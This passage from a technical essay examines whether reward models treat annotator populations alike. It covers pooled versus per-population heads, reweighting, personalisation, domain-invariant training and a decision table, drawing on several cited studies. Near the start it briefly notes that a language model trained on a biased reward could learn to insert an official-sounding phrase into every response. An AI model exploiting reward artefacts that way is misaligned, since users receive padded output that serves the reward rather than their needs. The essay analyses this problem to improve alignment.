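If a few comparisons shift in B for unrelated reasons, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel when the model fits one head to thousands of comparisons, but shifts with a common cause do not. Suppose an official-sounding phrase adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds in B and nothing in A, and the embedding has a separate direction for the phrase. With shared comparisons, the pooled head gives the phrase a reward of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in both populations. That is too small to matter in most comparisons, but a language model trained on this reward could learn to add the phrase to every response, including those to users in A.

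#### Different factors

A failure of configural invariance can harm models that share a small number of reward directions, but it does not by itself harm a single head, which has no factors. In the earlier example, only wishes for warmth vary in A, while wishes for warmth and information rise together in B. If wishes for warmth have a standard deviation of 1 in both populations, and 70% of the pooled data comes from A and 30% from B, the best single direction for warmth and information is about (1, 0.37). It misses about 12% of the variation in A and 17% in B, and it wrongly ties warmth to information for users in A. Adding a second shared direction is an easy fix if the embedding contains both qualities.

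### Checking whether a failure matters

Developers can refit a model without the equality constraints that failed and see whether their conclusions change. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) did this with a survey of people on a dating platform about AI agents that chat with matches on a user's behalf. Four questions measured willingness to use such an agent, and three measured willingness to deal with someone else's. Of the 2,499 people with complete answers, 212 took the survey in English and the rest in Russian.

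Two of the seven questions, both about other people's agents, worked differently in the two languages. One asked how people would feel if someone's agent replied to them, and the other asked about two agents chatting before their owners join. At the same level of willingness, English respondents more often chose answers such as "strange and frightening".

Leshchikova and colleagues then let the parameters of both questions differ by language, and their main result hardly changed. Engaging with someone else's agent required an estimated 0.69 standard deviations more willingness than using one's own, compared with 0.71 before. The correlation between the two kinds of willingness stayed at 0.92.

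The comparison between languages changed much more. The estimated difference in average willingness to deal with other people's agents, with English respondents more willing than Russian respondents, rose from 0.07 to 0.20. In the model with equal parameters, English respondents' higher willingness and their greater tendency to choose rejecting answers had nearly cancelled each other out. Even 0.20 is uncertain, because freeing two of the three questions leaves only one to anchor this factor.

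The published figure for the main result barely moved because it describes the 92% of respondents who answered in Russian. The threshold for engaging with someone else's agent was 0.31 in Russian and 0.47 in English, while the threshold for using one's own was about −0.38 in both languages. The gap between the two thresholds was therefore 0.69 in Russian and about 0.85 in English.

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide a failure in the same way. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models that each learned from two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. The groups had different tastes, and their sizes varied between models.

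| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

The average in the last column follows from the published accuracies. A developer who tracked only that average would see 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1, even though accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to worse than guessing.

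A reward model needs a separate check for each population. Developers can fit it once with the parameters for every comparison held equal across populations and once with those for the suspect comparisons free to differ, then test both fits on held-out choices from A and from B. They should also count how often the two fits rank a pair of responses differently, and compare which response each fit scores highest among many responses to the same prompt. This last check matters most for training.

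### Remedies and their costs

#### Dropping or rewriting comparisons

Dropping the shifted comparisons is the easiest remedy, but it can remove a real preference, and it changes S_g. If the dropped comparisons were the only ones that varied much in formality, the weight on formality will depend on the few remaining comparisons that vary in it at all. Rewriting the shifted comparisons keeps that variation but requires new judgments from every population.

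Training only on data that all annotators agree on did badly in an experiment reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to make language models less toxic. Training on all individual ratings lowered a toxicity score by 0.242, training on the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, and training only on responses with full agreement lowered it by 0.039. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so the last method discarded most of the data, which may explain much of its poor result. Having less data is a weaker explanation for why the majority's rating did worse than all individual ratings, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response and lowered the score by 0.229.

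#### Sharing directions and freeing some parameters

Developers can keep one set of directions, V, for everyone and give each population its own average position, α_g. With four directions, each new population adds four parameters. Developers can also let the intercepts of the shifted comparisons vary by population during training, so that the shifts no longer distort the positions.

A free intercept is specific to one comparison, so it cannot help score a new response. Nasipuri and colleagues face the same limit with a method that adds a separate correction to each response's reward and finds the smallest corrections that make the rewards agree with unanimous and majority preferences. Only the linear part of the reward can score unseen responses, so they also developed a version that penalises the linear part's own mistakes. On one dataset, this version violated the unanimity and majority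 requirements 16% less often than ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

The main drawback arises after training, when the system has to know or guess which population a user belongs to in order to use α_g. Many users will not fit the category.

#### Separate heads

A separate head avoids the averaging, but a small population may not supply enough data to fit one. Suppose Δ has a variance of 1 along each of K directions, B supplies 30% of the choices, and the heads of A and B are 0.2 apart in total. The pooled head is then wrong for B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while B's own head has a sampling variance of about 4 / n_B per direction, where n_B is the number of B's choices. The separate head becomes more accurate when

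n_B > 4K / (0.7 × 0.2²)

That is about 570 choices for four shared directions and about 585,000 for all 4,096 entries of an embedding. A penalty that keeps B's head close to the pooled one would reduce the second figure considerably, but the difference shows why sharing directions helps small populations.

Ali and colleagues trained separate language models on feedback from different social groups. Models trained on ratings by liberal or White participants scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings by conservative or Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The differences appeared only in the quality the model was trained on.

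These results do not show which group's model serves its own group better, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the models. Black participants had rated the original responses higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, perhaps because they use the scale differently or recognise emotional awareness in responses that GPT-4o-mini scores low. A model could therefore suit Black raters well and still receive a lower score.

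Oh and colleagues try to combine separate models with a common standard. They tune a reward model on one country's choices but reduce the weight of any choice that contradicts a general reward model r₀:

weight = min( exp( (r₀(chosen) − r₀(rejected)) / β ), 1 )

With β = 1, choosing a response that the general model scores 2 points lower than the alternative gets a weight of only 0.14. If people in a country make this choice 75% of the time, then after weighting, these choices count for 0.10 and the opposite choices for 0.25. The country's own model therefore learns a probability of 29% for this choice, which reverses a clear preference.

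In the published results, weighting alone predicted only 18% of the choices that contradict the general model, compared with 27% for ordinary tuning. Oh and colleagues do not consider this a defect, because they regard strong disagreement as a possible sign of noise or bias. Their best version also filters out choices that agree with the general model, and it predicted 63.4% of all choices, compared with 62.1% for ordinary tuning. With a newer reward model, the best version reached 63.0%, barely above the general model's 62.6%. The method suits countries whose preferences differ only slightly from the general model's, but it is a poor choice where an invariance test has found a large and consistent difference.

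#### Reweighting populations

Giving small populations more weight replaces π_g with weights the developer chooses, but it does not correct for differences in S_g. In the formality example, weighting A and B equally moves the pooled weight on formality from −0.21 to −0.48, because B's comparisons still vary more. A developer who wants an average of the populations' preferences could fit a head for each population and average the heads, which gives 0.32 with the original shares. Developers can also reweight responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that a suitable weighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can make the result robust to clones, which are extra copies of a response that would otherwise change the ranking.

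Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward has a lower bound proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the population. The same factor appears in the derivation above, where the pooled head differs from B's by (1 − π_B)(w_A − w_B) when the comparisons are shared. They propose a method that sorts users into groups by their choices, fits a reward model for each group, and trains the language model to raise the average reward of the worst-off group. When one simulated group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, ordinary training beat the starting model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. Their method won 57.5% and 60%, respectively.

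Finding the worst-off group requires comparing reward levels between groups, and choice data cannot support that comparison. Suppose assistant X earns an average reward of 1.0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while assistant Y earns 0.6 and 0.8. Worst-group training selects the assistant with the higher minimum, which is Y at 0.6. Adding 1 to every reward in B changes no choice probability, but it raises X's minimum to 1.0, so X is selected instead. Measuring rewards relative to the starting model's responses removes this arbitrary constant but doesn't put the two groups' rewards in the same unit. Erratic answers in B shrink its fitted rewards, which makes its gains look smaller than they are. Worst-group training therefore depends more on comparability between populations than separate reward heads do.

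#### Personalising for each user

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for learning each user's preferences instead of pooling them. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, Gârbacea expects a pooled model to favour directness. The derivation shows that the model could instead favour caveats if the 40% feel more strongly or judge more varied comparisons.

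Gârbacea also describes personalisation as helping some users without making others worse off. That would require good estimates of what each person wants, but in existing tests, personal reward terms did not reliably improve prediction. In response to the objection that preferences are unstable, Gârbacea calls for better models of when they change, but these would need even more data from each user.

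The essay's most useful contribution here is a set of limits on personalisation. It would allow personalisation of style, tone and level of detail, allow it with safeguards for value-laden topics, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. A developer can apply the same limits to populations. If A and B differ over formality, the developer can weight it separately for each, but needs a common rule if they differ over a request that could harm third parties.

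### Training that assumes invariance

Some methods make a reward model's embeddings look the same across populations. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents one such method, DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. A small critic network learns to tell the two domains' embeddings apart, while the language model learns to produce embeddings that the critic cannot distinguish. At the same time, a reward head learns from the labelled English comparisons.

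Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% in tests on Reddit questions translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. As in the transfer tests by Hong and colleagues, the translations kept the labels of the English originals, so the gain is not evidence of what Korean, Thai or Chinese speakers prefer.

The theory behind the method also assumes invariance. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the target domain is at most the error in the source domain plus a term for the distance between the two sets of data, but their proof uses one true reward function for both domains. If the two populations have different rewards, the bound needs another term for that difference, and its size cannot be estimated from unlabelled text. In the formality example, with English speakers as A and Korean speakers as B, DIAL could match the embeddings perfectly, learn A's head and apply it to B. Both training losses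 would be low, but DIAL would rank responses by a preference for formality that people in B do not share.

Matching embeddings across populations could also hide a difference from a later invariance test. If religious references are more common in B's texts, the critic can use them to identify texts from B, so training pushes the language model to remove them from the embedding. Choices in B that depend on religion would then look like noise. Researchers should run the test on an embedding trained without this matching, and use DIAL only where they have evidence that the populations share a reward.

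A separate reward head for each population may learn to reward signs of a culture instead of what people there want. The weaker reward models in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reacted more to superficial features, such as an explicit cultural label, than to cultural content. A head for Mexican users built on such a model's embedding might therefore reward any response that mentions Mexico.

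Repeating that experiment on a newly trained head would expose the problem, but translated general benchmarks probably would not. The same researchers built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, in which a reward model picks the culturally appropriate response from four. Reward models' scores on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well language models trained with those reward models handled cultural tasks, while their CARB scores explained more than 60%. However, CARB's correct answers come from cultural reference material, so it mainly tests knowledge of a culture. Developers still need choices from the people concerned.

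### From test result to training choice

No experiment has compared these remedies after an invariance test on a reward model, so the recommendations below are based on the derivations and indirect evidence.

| Test result | Training choice | Main cost or check |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar invariance holds and average wishes are similar | One pooled head | Comparisons must be equally varied in every population |
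| Scalar invariance holds but average wishes differ | Shared directions with a position for each population, and a common rule where responses could harm others | The system must know a user's population |
| A few comparisons shift and have nothing in common | Shared directions, with the shifted intercepts free | Refit and compare rankings in each population |
| The shifted comparisons share a phrase or quality | New wording if the wording is the cause, otherwise an extra direction with separate weights | Bilingual annotators or interviews to find the cause |
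| Some loadings differ or change sign | Separate loadings for those comparisons | Fewer anchors for estimating what individuals want |
| The factors differ | More directions, or separate models | Many more choices from small populations |
| The sample is too small, or the fit criteria disagree | A pooled head for now, with accuracy reported for each population | More annotators before any claim of invariance |
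| Nobody recorded the annotators' populations | A model that estimates a distribution of rewards for each response | It finds disputed responses but not the cause |
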